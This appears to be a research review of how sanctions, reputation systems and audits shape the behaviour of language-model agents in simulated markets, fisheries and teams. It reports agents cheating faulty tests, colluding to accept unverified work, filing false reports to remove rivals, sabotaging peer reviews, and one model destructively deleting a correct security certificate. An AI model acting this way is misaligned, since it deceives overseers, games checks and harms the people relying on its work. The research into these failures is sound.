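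With punishment, players see one another's contributions and may then spend tokens to punish others. Each token spent takes three from the target and earns the punisher nothing directly, so a purely selfish player would leave punishing to others. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, found that people still punish free riders heavily, and more so the further their contributions fall below the group's standard. The threat of punishment sustained almost complete cooperation. In the human data that Teo uses as a benchmark, punishment raises final-round contributions from 3.0 tokens to 15.2.

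Teo's agents ran on six sizes of one model, Qwen 2.5, and none of them showed a similar gain.

| Model size (billions of parameters) | Final contribution without punishment | Final contribution with punishment | Extra punishment received per token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 9.5 | 0.07 |
| 1.5 | 13.0 | 10.8 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 9.1 | −0.01 |
| 7 | 15.6 | 13.6 | 0.54 |
| 14 | 12.5 | 10.3 | 0.41 |
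| 32 | 8.0 | 7.5 | −0.25 |

At three of the six model sizes, agents clearly punished high contributors more than low ones, which gave everyone a reason to contribute less. People sometimes do this too, usually because free riders retaliate against those who punished them. Revenge is an unlikely explanation for the agents' behavior, because Teo found almost no link between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it dealt in the next. Only the largest model mainly punished low contributors, and even there contributions did not rise.

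The targeting results are unreliable because they changed with the model's size and the prompt's wording. Teo's software also counted unreadable answers as no punishment, so the agents may have punished more than it recorded. The finding that punishment did not increase cooperation is more consistent. Calling the penalty a fee, a deduction or "points" made little difference, and contributions ended above the level without punishment in only one of 16 combinations of model and label, by about half a token. But all the models are small and belong to one family, so larger current models might do better.

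Punishment may work better when combined with other mechanisms. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, simulated agents that harvest a shared resource, punish peers at their own expense, learn how successful peers behave, and vote on a rule for the group. They report that punishment and social learning can produce cooperation with several language models. In simulations with simple programmed agents, cooperation faded after they switched punishment off. But the language-model agents had all these mechanisms at once, so it is hard to tell how much punishment contributed.

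### Choosing to allow punishment

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose, in each of 15 rounds, between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group without sanctions. Each agent then contributed up to 20 tokens to its group's pot, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. In the sanctioning group, each agent could then spend up to 20 more tokens on rewards and punishments. Each token spent gave another member one token or took away three. Agents appeared under new names every round, so they could not build reputations.

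| Players | Average contribution | Share of choices for the sanctioning group | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, in an earlier experiment | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | 1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
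| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 |

Llama, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o nearly always joined the sanctioning group but almost never punished anyone, so actual punishment can't explain much of their cooperation, although the threat of it might. The reasoning models, in the last five rows, contributed less. With medium reasoning, o3-mini always chose the sanctioning group and punished fairly often, but still contributed only about half its tokens.

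Punishment also reduced the agents' earnings. Without it, o3-mini with high reasoning would have earned 40 + 0.6 × 12.6, or about 47.5 tokens per round, at its average contribution of 12.6. It earned 37, so punishment removed roughly 10 tokens per agent per round. Each agent would have earned more, 40 tokens per round, if nobody had contributed or punished.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning can make models less cooperative. Li and Shirado, in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, likewise found that reasoning models cooperated less across six games and did less to enforce norms. But the agents' changing names removed one good reason to cooperate. ALIGN's reasoning models, which gossiped under stable names, helped others when a good reputation benefited them, so the selfishness of reasoning models elsewhere may partly be a correct response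 to the rules.

Groups of agents also seem reluctant to write punishment into their own rules. *Internal vs. External* (2026) compared rules that agents agreed on by deliberation with rules that an outside optimiser evolved for them. In a public goods game, the optimiser produced a rule telling agents to spend one token punishing anyone who contributed less than 10. One deliberating group instead set a minimum contribution of 1% of each player's wealth and automatically deducted any shortfall, so no agent had to pay for enforcement.

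### Fines and complaints in a simulated market

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several kinds of enforcement in one market. Eighteen agents running DeepSeek-V3 each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. An agent lost 1 point for each unit it made and earned 3 for each unit of a needed good it consumed. Agents bartered with seven to nine neighbours, and either side of a trade could take the other's goods without delivering its own. Agents were prompted to care only about their own earnings.

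The market ran for 200 rounds under each of eight conditions. The researchers added four cheats after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. All were simple programs that cheated in every trade. The table shows how many points the average honest agent earned.

| Condition | Main rule | Rounds 1–50 | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | A neutral program completes trades for agents that delegate to it | 359 | 1,556 |
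| Changing partners | Agents cut links with cheats and request new ones | 339 | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Automatic warnings, then fines, then suspension | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | Agents can warn one another but have no formal remedy | 318 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | A party that breaks a contract pays the victim 6 points | 271 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation | Everyone sees a score based on past trades | 283 | 1,105 |
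| Complaint court | Victims can sue for compensation | 206 | 852 |
| Peer punishment | An agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another | 189 | 685 |

Agents punished their peers anonymously, so a target could not retaliate, but the market announced each punishment to everyone as a deterrent. Honest agents earned 43% less than with communication alone. Ng and Shen explain this as free riding, with each agent hoping that others would pay to punish the cheats. Free riding can explain why punishment failed to help, but not why earnings fell. If nobody had punished, earnings should have resembled those in the market with communication only, but they were already 41% lower in the first 50 rounds, before any programmed cheats arrived. Agents may have punished one another, since each point spent on punishment destroys four points in total, or the threat of punishment may have discouraged trade.

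In the complaint court, a victim paid 1 point to file, and an adjudicator checked the complaint against the public ledger of trades. A guilty agent paid 5 points, of which the victim received 3. An agent that filed a false or invalid complaint paid a further 2. A victim therefore gained 2 points if its complaint succeeded and lost 3 if it failed, so filing was worthwhile if the chance of winning was above 60%. A real victim whose complaint was supported by the ledger should usually have had a much better chance than that. Yet the fee and the risk of a fine deterred agents from filing, and cheats rarely faced prosecution.

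The fine was also too small to deter larger thefts. An agent that kept one unit it owed could trade it for another worth 3 points, so a fine of 5 points would make this unprofitable if more than 60% of such thefts led to a conviction. Keeping two units was worth up to 6 points, so it could be profitable even if conviction was certain. A marketplace could fix this by raising the fine with the size of the theft. It could also refund the filing fee to successful complainants.

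More generally, charging people for reporting violations risks reducing cooperation. *Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models a population in which an institution can penalize defectors, peers who punish them, or both. Cooperation is highest when the institution penalizes only defectors and falls almost to zero when it penalizes only the peer punishers. The court's fee is much milder, but it also falls on those who enforce the rules. However, abolishing the penalty for false complaints would encourage malicious reporting.

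The regulator could act without a complaint from a victim. Among other things, it watched for agents that had cheated in more than 40% of their trades over the last five rounds, or had cheated the same partner at least three times. It issued a warning, then fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, then a three-round suspension, and eased the penalties after two clean rounds. Honest agents earned 7% more than with communication alone, and their earnings were more equal than in any other condition. Ng and Shen adapted the design from *Institutional AI* (2026), which found that enforced sanctions curbed collusion among firms choosing how much to produce, while a written ban did not do so reliably.

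Only the first 50 rounds of Ng and Shen's test bear directly on deterrence, because the programmed cheats in later rounds could not respond to a fine. An honest agent's best options were to avoid trading with them or to prevent theft, and the two most successful mechanisms do that. The public score was badly suited to this because everyone started at a perfect 1 and each theft cut the score by only a tenth of its value. A new cheat had to steal seven times in a row to fall below 0.5. Each condition was run only once, so small differences between neighbouring rows mean little. Peer punishment and the court did poorly enough that their results deserve more weight, but those results still need repeating.

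### Restitution and expulsion

Cutting ties with cheats worked well in that market, where each theft harmed one trading partner. Expulsion is less useful when the damage spreads through a shared resource. *Restitution Over Deterrence* tested this in a simulated fishery, where one greedy outsider reduced the fish stock to zero within two or three rounds. Social pressure didn't stop the collapse. When a majority of agents could vote to return the outsider's catch to the water immediately, results improved by a factor of 2.7 to 4.3 across four model families. Expelling the outsider or returning the catch later was less effective.

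The likely reason is that fish left in the water multiply. *Theory of Scene* (2026) describes a standard version of the fishery with five agents and 100 tons of fish. After each month's harvest, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tons. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 remain and grow back to 100. Suppose an outsider takes another 40, leaving only 10. The table shows what the stock would be at the start of the next month.

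| Response to the outsider | Fish next month |
|---|---|
| Return the 40 tons immediately | 100 tons |
| Return the 40 tons a month later | 60 tons |
| Expel the outsider but let it keep the catch | 20 tons |

After an expulsion, the five remaining agents could no longer take 10 tons each. They would have to stop fishing for three months to let the stock recover fully, and if they kept taking 10 tons each, they would wipe it out. Expulsion prevents another theft but doesn't repair the damage already done. On an open network it may not even prevent another theft, because the outsider can return under a new name. Seizing the catch works even if the outsider changes names.

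Restitution has its own weakness as a deterrent. A thief who only has to return what it took loses nothing by trying, and it gains whenever nobody notices. If g is the gain from a theft and p the chance of being caught, the thief must pay an additional fine of more than

g(1 − p)/p

to make theft unprofitable on average. With a 50% chance of being caught, the fine must exceed the gain itself, and with a 20% chance it must be more than four times the gain. In a fishery where everyone can see every catch, p is close to 1 and restitution may be enough. Brightline's customers have less chance of noticing thin gloves. They would need a fine as well, and restitution would be possible only if the marketplace held the payment in escrow or the operator had assets that it could seize.

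Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly restrained the outsider through conversation alone. The paper cites the contrast with the other models as evidence that formal enforcement works because it doesn't depend on anyone responding to social pressure. The vote needs an honest majority, though, because a dishonest one could take fish from an agent that had followed the rules.

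### What onlookers learn from a penalty

A marketplace that penalizes Brightline publicly may hope to deter other sellers too, but they also learn from the announcement what Brightline did. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how agents react to a teammate's cheating in 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. The instructions were not to write code just to satisfy the test, and to report a problem that could not be solved as specified. Most experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

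Before submitting, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. If the record contained only honest work, 4% of agents cheated. In one experiment, Vaid gave agents a record with a real agent's cheat and changed only what the record said about it:

- When the record marked the cheat as accepted, 96% of agents cheated.
- When a further line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the teammate, 68% cheated.
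- When the record marked the cheat as rejected from the start, most agents still cheated.

The audit line reduced cheating by 28 percentage points, but agents that read it still cheated far more often than those that had seen only honest work. Because the line combined a correction with a penalty, the experiment can't separate the effect of learning that the cheat was unacceptable from the effect of learning that a teammate was punished. The line also included no warning that audits would continue.

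Vaid suggests two reasons why cheating spreads. Agents treat the acceptance of an earlier cheat as permission, and they often cited it in their written reasoning. The record also shows them how to pass a faulty test that they could not pass honestly. A penalty can withdraw the permission, but agents can still see the method. This may be why an AI reviewer gave little protection. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats still cheated.

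Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. In one experiment where the record didn't label the cheat as accepted or rejected, 61 of 80 agents copied it when no one warned them, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. In another, 20% of warned agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record showed it as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that honest agents' warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

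Behavior also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that had been accepted. Every task involved programming and a test that honest work could not pass, so a seller that can make money honestly may be less likely to copy a penalized rival.

### Penalties for established collusion

Agents that have already profited from breaking a rule together may be harder to deter than onlookers. Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied pairs of agents that checked each other's work on software bugs. The rules allowed an agent to accept its partner's work only after reading the complete log. But each log was at least 2,000 characters long, and the agents could exchange only messages of up to 200 characters, so an agent that followed the rules had to reject everything. Accepting usually earned more points,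 however, because each correct verdict earned 10.

Cahyono counted a round as collusion when both agents accepted, and saved each pair's history after the second such round. He then resumed the same histories under different conditions, with 15 pairs for each of three models. The table shows the share of later rounds in which the agents colluded.

| Change | GPT-6 Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
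|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 10-point penalty, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| 10-point penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Rewards end, and agents know it | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Rewards continue, one agent replaced | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Rewards end, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewards end, both memories wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 10-point penalty was only as large as the reward for a correct verdict, so it gave agents little reason to reject. Suppose an agent is 90% sure that its partner's work is correct. Without the penalty, it earns an average of 9 points by accepting and 1 by rejecting. With the penalty, it loses an average of 1 point by accepting, so rejecting is better by only 2 points. An agent that is certain the work is correct gains nothing by rejecting it. A larger penalty might have had more effect, but size can't explain why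 the same 10 points affected GPT-6 Luna so much more when a message named the violation. As with the SPARC notes to sellers, the explanation affected behavior more than the lost points did.

This supports one of the demands in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, which argues that agent societies need sanctions that are interpretable, legitimate, proportional and reversible, not simply more punishment. But an explanation was not enough for the other two models, which still colluded in more than 80% of rounds after the audit message.

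Replacing one of the two agents, a form of expulsion, had mixed results. After rewards ended, the newcomer always followed the rule, so the pair stopped colluding. But the remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. While rewards continued, collusion often returned. It re-formed within five rounds in half of the GPT-6 Luna runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs, compared with 2 and 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also re-formed in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model.

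Collusion ended at once when Cahyono removed its cause by telling the agents that complete logs could now get through. When he planted faulty work for one of them to check, agents that had been colluding accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases, and agents with wiped memories never did. The repair did not depend on catching a violation first. But the case was unusual because the agents had been breaking a rule that made their task impossible. Firms that fix prices are able to obey the law, so there may be no comparable fault to repair.

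A marketplace should still look for such a fault before it punishes an agent. *Deliberative Curation* proposes quarantining malfunctioning agents, with a deadline after which ordinary sanctions apply, and notifying the operator once violations escalate. The proposal treats random errors as a sign of malfunction and systematic bias as a sign of bad intent. Cahyono's colluders would probably look malicious by that test because they broke the rule consistently, even though the underlying fault was a 200-character limit.

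## False accusations against compliant agents

Agents that can report rule-breakers to a marketplace can also report competitors that have done nothing wrong. Suppose Northway, a rival glove seller, falsely tells the marketplace that Brightline's gloves tear. If the marketplace suspends Brightline, Northway may get Brightline's orders. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt test how language-model agents use peer reports and compare five ways of handling them.

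### Three competitions with peer reports

The agents competed for up to 15 rounds in three simulated settings.

| Setting | How agents earned rewards | Source of the rules | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Winning votes from 64 simulated users for posts promoting a product | Meta's advertising policies | 16, 32 or 64 |
| Chatbots | Beating another chatbot in a vote of five simulated users | OpenAI's usage policies and terms | 16, 32 or 64 |
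| Fishery | Catching up to 100 fish a round from a shared lake | A United Nations code for responsible fishing | 4 to 20 |

In each round, an agent could report any other agent and give a reason. The only penalty was permanent removal, after which an agent earned nothing.

Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad ones by finetuning a model (training it further) on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code, none of which concerned the competitions or the reporting system. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave on unrelated tasks. The good agents in these runs were finetuned on the same amount of good advice and secure code, so extra training alone can't explain the differences between the groups.

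The other bad agents were ordinary models with hostile prompts. The mildest prompt told them to win at all costs but did not mention reporting. A second hinted that they could use the enforcement system to eliminate competitors, and a third told them to file reports with invented justifications. The good agents in these runs had a friendly prompt that asked them to follow the rules and report violations.

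### Why agents filed false reports

Ye and Steinhardt first removed every agent that anyone reported. In the marketing and chatbot settings, finetuned bad agents' reports were false much more often than good agents' reports, and compliant agents were removed almost as fast as violators. Some bad agents stated their motive in their written reasoning. One planned to eliminate competition by reporting agents with similar products.

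In the fishery, the same kind of finetuned agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to the agents' incentives. A marketer benefits from the removal of any rival, honest or not, because they all compete for the same votes. In a fishery, heavy fishing reduces everyone's future catch, so even a selfish agent has good reason to report the heaviest fishers, who are also the most likely to be breaking the rules.

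This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since removing a careful fisher also leaves more fish for the others. Better information may also have helped, because every fisher could see every other fisher's catch, while marketers saw only the 4 to 16 most popular posts. A higher rate of violations is a less likely explanation, because in samples the researchers used to check their results, their AI judge flagged 56% of the chatbots and 55% of the fishers.

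In the fishery, agents prompted only to win at all costs filed far more false reports than the finetuned agents, and runs collapsed within three rounds because so few agents were left. Sharing a resource is therefore not enough to make agents report honestly. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the indiscriminate reporting to explicit instructions, but the mildest prompt gave no instructions about reporting. It described the rewards as finite and the other agents as opponents to dominate, which may have led agents to treat every fisher as a rival.

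The main findings for finetuned agents also held for a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. Increasing the harmful training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples led to more false reports in the marketing setting. The number of competitors made no clear difference in any setting.

Agents can misuse power over their rivals even without harmful training. *When Reviews Gate Access* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulated a scientific conference where agents reviewed one another's papers and competed for a limited number of places. The rules openly gave reviewers the option of marking a rival down. Reviewers without allies did so in 11% to 20% of the cases where they could. Members of five-agent rings did so in about 30% of cases with Qwen3.7-Flash and 75% to 80% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

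Rings have more to gain from sabotage than lone saboteurs. A lone saboteur can't choose who gets the place it frees, but a ring of five with a shared goal is five times as likely to benefit, at the same risk of discovery. Yet when the researchers told ring members to count only their own papers, DeepSeek members still sabotaged 39% of the time, compared with 12% for other reviewers. A group of allied sellers may therefore attack outsiders even when the individual attacker gains little.

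### From automatic removal to reliability scores

Under automatic removal, which Ye and Steinhardt call Naive, a false report has the same effect as a true one. The next mechanism, Checked, sends each report to a verifier, a very small language model that reads the rules, the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the accuser's reason. The marketplace removes the accused only if the verifier finds a clear violation. Checked stops many false reports, but every report costs money to verify, and an agent whose report fails can file another in the next round for free.

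Backfire removes the accuser if the verifier rejects its report, a far harsher penalty than the fine for false complaints in Ng and Shen's market. The rule removes agents that repeatedly make false accusations, but it also removes an honest agent if it makes one mistake or if the verifier wrongly rejects its correct report.

RepVote avoids this by giving each agent a reliability score as a reporter. The formula is a Beta score that starts with two imaginary true reports and one imaginary false one:

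score = (2 + true reports) / (3 + true reports + false reports)

A newcomer therefore starts at 2/3. When an agent reports Brightline, its score adds to a running total of suspicion against Brightline. The verifier runs a check once the total reaches 2/3, so one report from a newcomer is enough. After the check, the scores of everyone who contributed go up or down, and the total returns to zero. A newcomer that files a false report drops to 1/2, so its next report won't trigger a check unless there is already some suspicion against the target.

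RepVote's weakness is that agents can offset false reports with true ones. An agent that files two true reports for every false one keeps its score at 2/3 indefinitely. Northway could report a few obvious cheats, then use the credit it earned to falsely accuse Brightline. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering.

EscRepVote makes each false report more costly than the one before:

score = (2 + true reports) / (3 + true reports + k × (1 + 2 + … + number of false reports))

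With k set to 3, the first false report adds 3 to the denominator, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9. A newcomer starts at 2/3 and drops to 2/6, or 1/3, after its first false report and to 2/12, or 1/6, after its second. To return to 2/3, it would need 6 true reports after one false report, 18 after two and 36 after three, compared with 2, 4 and 6 under RepVote.

The table shows what happens to an agent that keeps filing two true reports for every false one.

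| True reports | False reports | Score under RepVote | Score under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.67 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.67 | 0.06 |

An agent that files 300 reports can make 100 of them false under RepVote and still keep a score of at least 2/3, but only 9 under EscRepVote.

The escalation also punishes honest agents that report often. A careful buyer that is right nine times out of ten would have a score of 0.67 after 20 reports, but only 0.51 after 50 and 0.36 after 100. Few agents would file that many in 15 rounds, but in a marketplace that ran for years, the most active honest reporters would gradually lose influence. A fixed penalty of 3 per false report would be a compromise. The careful buyer's score would settle at 0.75, but a launderer could include 42 false reports in 300. Ye and Steinhardt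 analyse this version mathematically but do not test it in the simulations.

The mechanisms could do little to deter false reports, because agents never learned their reliability scores or whether the verifier had accepted their reports. From the prompt, agents knew only that a report might get its target banned, and the only result they saw was a list of banned agents. Any improvement therefore came mainly from the mechanisms discounting or removing bad reporters.

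### How the five mechanisms performed

Ye and Steinhardt summarise each mechanism's true and false positive rates with the normalised AUC (area under the curve). They plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate and divide the area under the curve by the area for random removal over the same range. A score of 1 is no better than chance. For example, suppose a mechanism ends up removing 20% of compliant agents. As that share rises from 0 to 20%, random removal would remove 10% of violators on average, so a mechanism that averaged 30% would score 3.

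| Setting and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, finetuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, given a hint | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, finetuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
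| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, given a hint | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, finetuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, given a hint | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

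Naive did worse than chance in five of the 12 settings. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 and never scored below 1.77, so it is the safest choice for a marketplace that doesn't know what kind of cheats it will face.

Backfire was best in five of the six settings where the prompt hinted at or ordered abuse, because agents that file many false reports soon get removed. But among finetuned chatbots it scored 0.72, the worst result in the table, probably because honest reporters were removed when they or the verifier made mistakes. RepVote had the highest score overall, 7.65, in the fishery with finetuned agents, where most reports were accurate anyway.

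The highest possible score is 2 divided by the final false positive rate, so a mechanism that removes 10% of compliant agents can score up to 20, while one that removes half of them can score at most 4. A mechanism can therefore score high without catching most violators. The scores are also noisy. For chatbots told to win, EscRepVote averaged 3.93 over eight runs but 3.13 over four runs in a separate comparison. Its consistency across settings is therefore more convincing than its lead in any one of them.

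Reliability scores did not always reduce the computation used for verification. EscRepVote used less than Checked in eight settings, but the difference ranged from 37% less to 71% more. RepVote used less than Checked in only five settings, and Backfire did in nine. One possible reason is that a mechanism that keeps more agents in the competition leaves more of them to file reports.

All the error rates depend on how another AI model classified the agents' behavior. Ye and Steinhardt used GPT-5 mini as the judge and compared a sample of its verdicts with those of a stronger model, GPT-5.4. The two models agreed on 81% to 89% of agents, and most disagreements were over violations that GPT-5 mini had missed. Among the agents that GPT-5 mini had judged compliant, GPT-5.4 found violations by 13% in marketing, 28% in the chatbot setting and 37% in the fishery. Some reports counted as false were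 therefore probably true, and the mechanisms may have removed fewer innocent agents than the error rates suggest.

The simulations also used equal numbers of good and bad agents, with none in between. A real seller may be honest about quality but not about delivery times. Violators may also be much rarer in practice, which would raise the share of innocent agents among those removed.

### Verifiers that repeat the accusation

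Checking reports helps less if the verifier tends to believe the accuser. Arslan (2026), in *Audit Without Verification*, tested this in a simulated supply chain with six agents, which belonged to one, three or six companies depending on the run. Each agent reported on its step, and an AI auditor read the reports to find out whether anything had gone wrong and who was responsible.

In 7,996 cases with no fault and no complaint, the auditor never accused anyone. But when an agent had raised a false alarm, the auditor named an innocent party in 34.4% of cases with GPT-4.1 mini agents and 62.6% with Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. These alarms were honest mistakes, and a competitor that chose its words to persuade the auditor might get innocent parties named more often. The verifier in Ye and Steinhardt's mechanisms also reads the accuser's reason, and they acknowledge that they did not test attacks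 on the verifier.

One remedy is to show the auditor what an agent observed but hide whom it blames. Arslan deleted a single line naming the suspected source of the fault. In cases with a real fault and GPT-4.1 mini agents, this had opposite effects depending on whether the agents had blamed the right party:

- When none of them had, the auditor's accuracy rose from 4.1% to 45.2%.
- When at least one had, it fell from 70.5% to 55.7%.

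At these rates, hiding the suspect is worthwhile if the reports miss the real culprit more than about 26% of the time. A stronger auditor, GPT-5, did not solve the problem. When the agents were wrong, it found the real culprit in only 5% of cases with the line naming the suspect and 28% without it.

Agents with no auditing role can also pass on accusations. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher posing as an agent's owner got the agent to email its entire mailing list a fabricated accusation against someone.

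A marketplace could instead ask a panel of other agents to judge complaints, but how it chooses them matters. Li and colleagues prove two results about reviewers who want to help their allies, and the same mathematics applies to a ring that wants to convict an innocent seller. If a marketplace draws four judges at random from 1,000 agents, a ring of 20 has about an 8% chance of getting at least one member onto the panel, and that chance shrinks as the market grows. But if agents can volunteer and each ring member has a 10% chance of acceptance, the ring's chance is at least 88%, however large the market is.

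### How accused agents react

A false accusation can cause harm even if no marketplace acts on it, because the accused agent may try to fix something that isn't broken. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks involving work that was already correct. In each task, a message or file blamed the work for a later problem. The agent could find records that supported the work, but it could not get the facts that would settle the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

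In one task, a manager blamed an approved security certificate for a website fault. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the certificate, even though it recognised that it had no replacement and that removing it would cut off secure access to the site.

The table shows how often seven of the models accepted at least some of the blame and how often they damaged the work.

| Model | Accepted blame | Damaged correct work |
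|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8.7% | 19.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.0% | 23.4% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29.0% | 27.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 48.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 51.8% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 68.7% | 60.0% |

The models failed in different ways. In 95% of the cases where Qwen 3.5 9B did damage, it had first accepted the blame. Claude Opus 5 rarely accepted blame, and in 59% of the cases where it did damage, it had already cited the evidence that the work was correct. An operator therefore can't judge an agent's resistance to false blame from its replies alone. Accusations from people in authority did more harm than other kinds of pressure. Agents also made less use of the supporting evidence when they had just completed the work themselves.

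The accusations came from users, teammates and project files, not from rival agents. But a competitor that can message Brightline could make similar accusations. If Northway, posing as a customer, blames Brightline's box-weighing step for short deliveries, Brightline may drop the step and start making the mistakes Northway accused it of. Later complaints would then be true, and a verifier would be right to uphold them.

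Mao and colleagues also tested safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3, which together damaged correct work in 41.9% of runs. A written rule requiring new, checkable evidence before an agent could undo verified work cut this to 13.2%. Software that blocked irreversible actions when the agent seemed to be confessing falsely or overlooking evidence cut it to 10.8%. But every accusation in the tests was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would have scored perfectly. An operator would also need to know how often these safeguards stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

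### Challenging a false accusation

None of the agents in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations could challenge their removal. An appeal would let the accused point out evidence that the verifier missed, but guilty agents would appeal too, and someone would have to pay for the extra checks. Ye and Steinhardt suggest using a cheap verifier first and a more expensive one for the cases that remain. They also suggest lighter penalties, such as temporary suspension, which would harm innocent agents less but deter less effectively. A marketplace could also give less weight to an agent's reports against its direct rivals. But Northway may know more about gloves than most buyers do, so its reports could still be valuable.

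*AUDITA* (2026) proposes a formal way to show that an agent has been framed. Each operator registers a standard for its agent's behaviour in advance, such as how the agent acts with a clean prompt. An investigator then replays the incident, replacing the suspicious actions with what the standard would have produced. If the charge against Brightline disappears when the replay leaves out Northway's false report, anyone can repeat the runs with and without the report to confirm that it was responsible. The method also grades how much each party contributed to the framing. However, it searches every combination of suspicious actions, and 20 actions produce more than a million combinations.

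## How logs affect the rate and fairness of sanctions

An investigator can replay an incident only if someone recorded it. If Brightline's system logged the weight of each box, the marketplace can work out whether the clinic's 100 missing pairs of gloves left the warehouse. Without a log, the marketplace has to take either the clinic's word or Brightline's.

Logs can raise or lower the number of sanctions. They help a marketplace find violations it would have missed, which leads to more sanctions, but sellers that know about the logs may break fewer rules. Logs also make whoever decides on penalties more certain of the facts. This may lead them to punish violators that would have escaped for lack of evidence, and to spare honest sellers that would have been punished on suspicion.

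The table shows how these effects could combine in an imaginary market of 100 sellers.

| Situation | Violators | Violators sanctioned | Innocent sellers sanctioned | All sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No log | 20 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| The log exposes more violations | 20 | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| It also deters half the violators | 10 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| It also clears most innocent suspects | 10 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

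The total number of sanctions rises by a third and then falls to half its original level, although the marketplace catches 80% of violators in each of the last three rows. The total is therefore a poor measure of whether a log works.

A log's value as a deterrent depends on whether sellers care more about the chance of a penalty or its size. A $100 fine imposed half the time and a $500 fine imposed a tenth of the time both cost a violator $50 on average. But Baumann and Friehe's *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt* reports a laboratory experiment with people in which potential violators responded strongly to the chance of punishment and not to its size. Sousa (2010) likewise found that sanctions failed to increase cooperation when enforcement was unlikely. If operators behave the same way, better logs would deter them more than heavier fines. But someone still has to use the logs. The complaint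 court in Ng and Shen's market could check accusations against a public ledger, but its fees discouraged victims from filing.

### Agents that expected an auditor

*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) tested whether agents behave better when they expect an auditor. The study used seven models to form 420 teams of three agents. As in Vaid's experiments, each agent had a programming task with a faulty test that honest code could not pass. A scripted fourth member admitted to cheating on its own task, described how it had honestly reported the problem, or stayed silent. Half the teams also read that a human auditor would review their chat.

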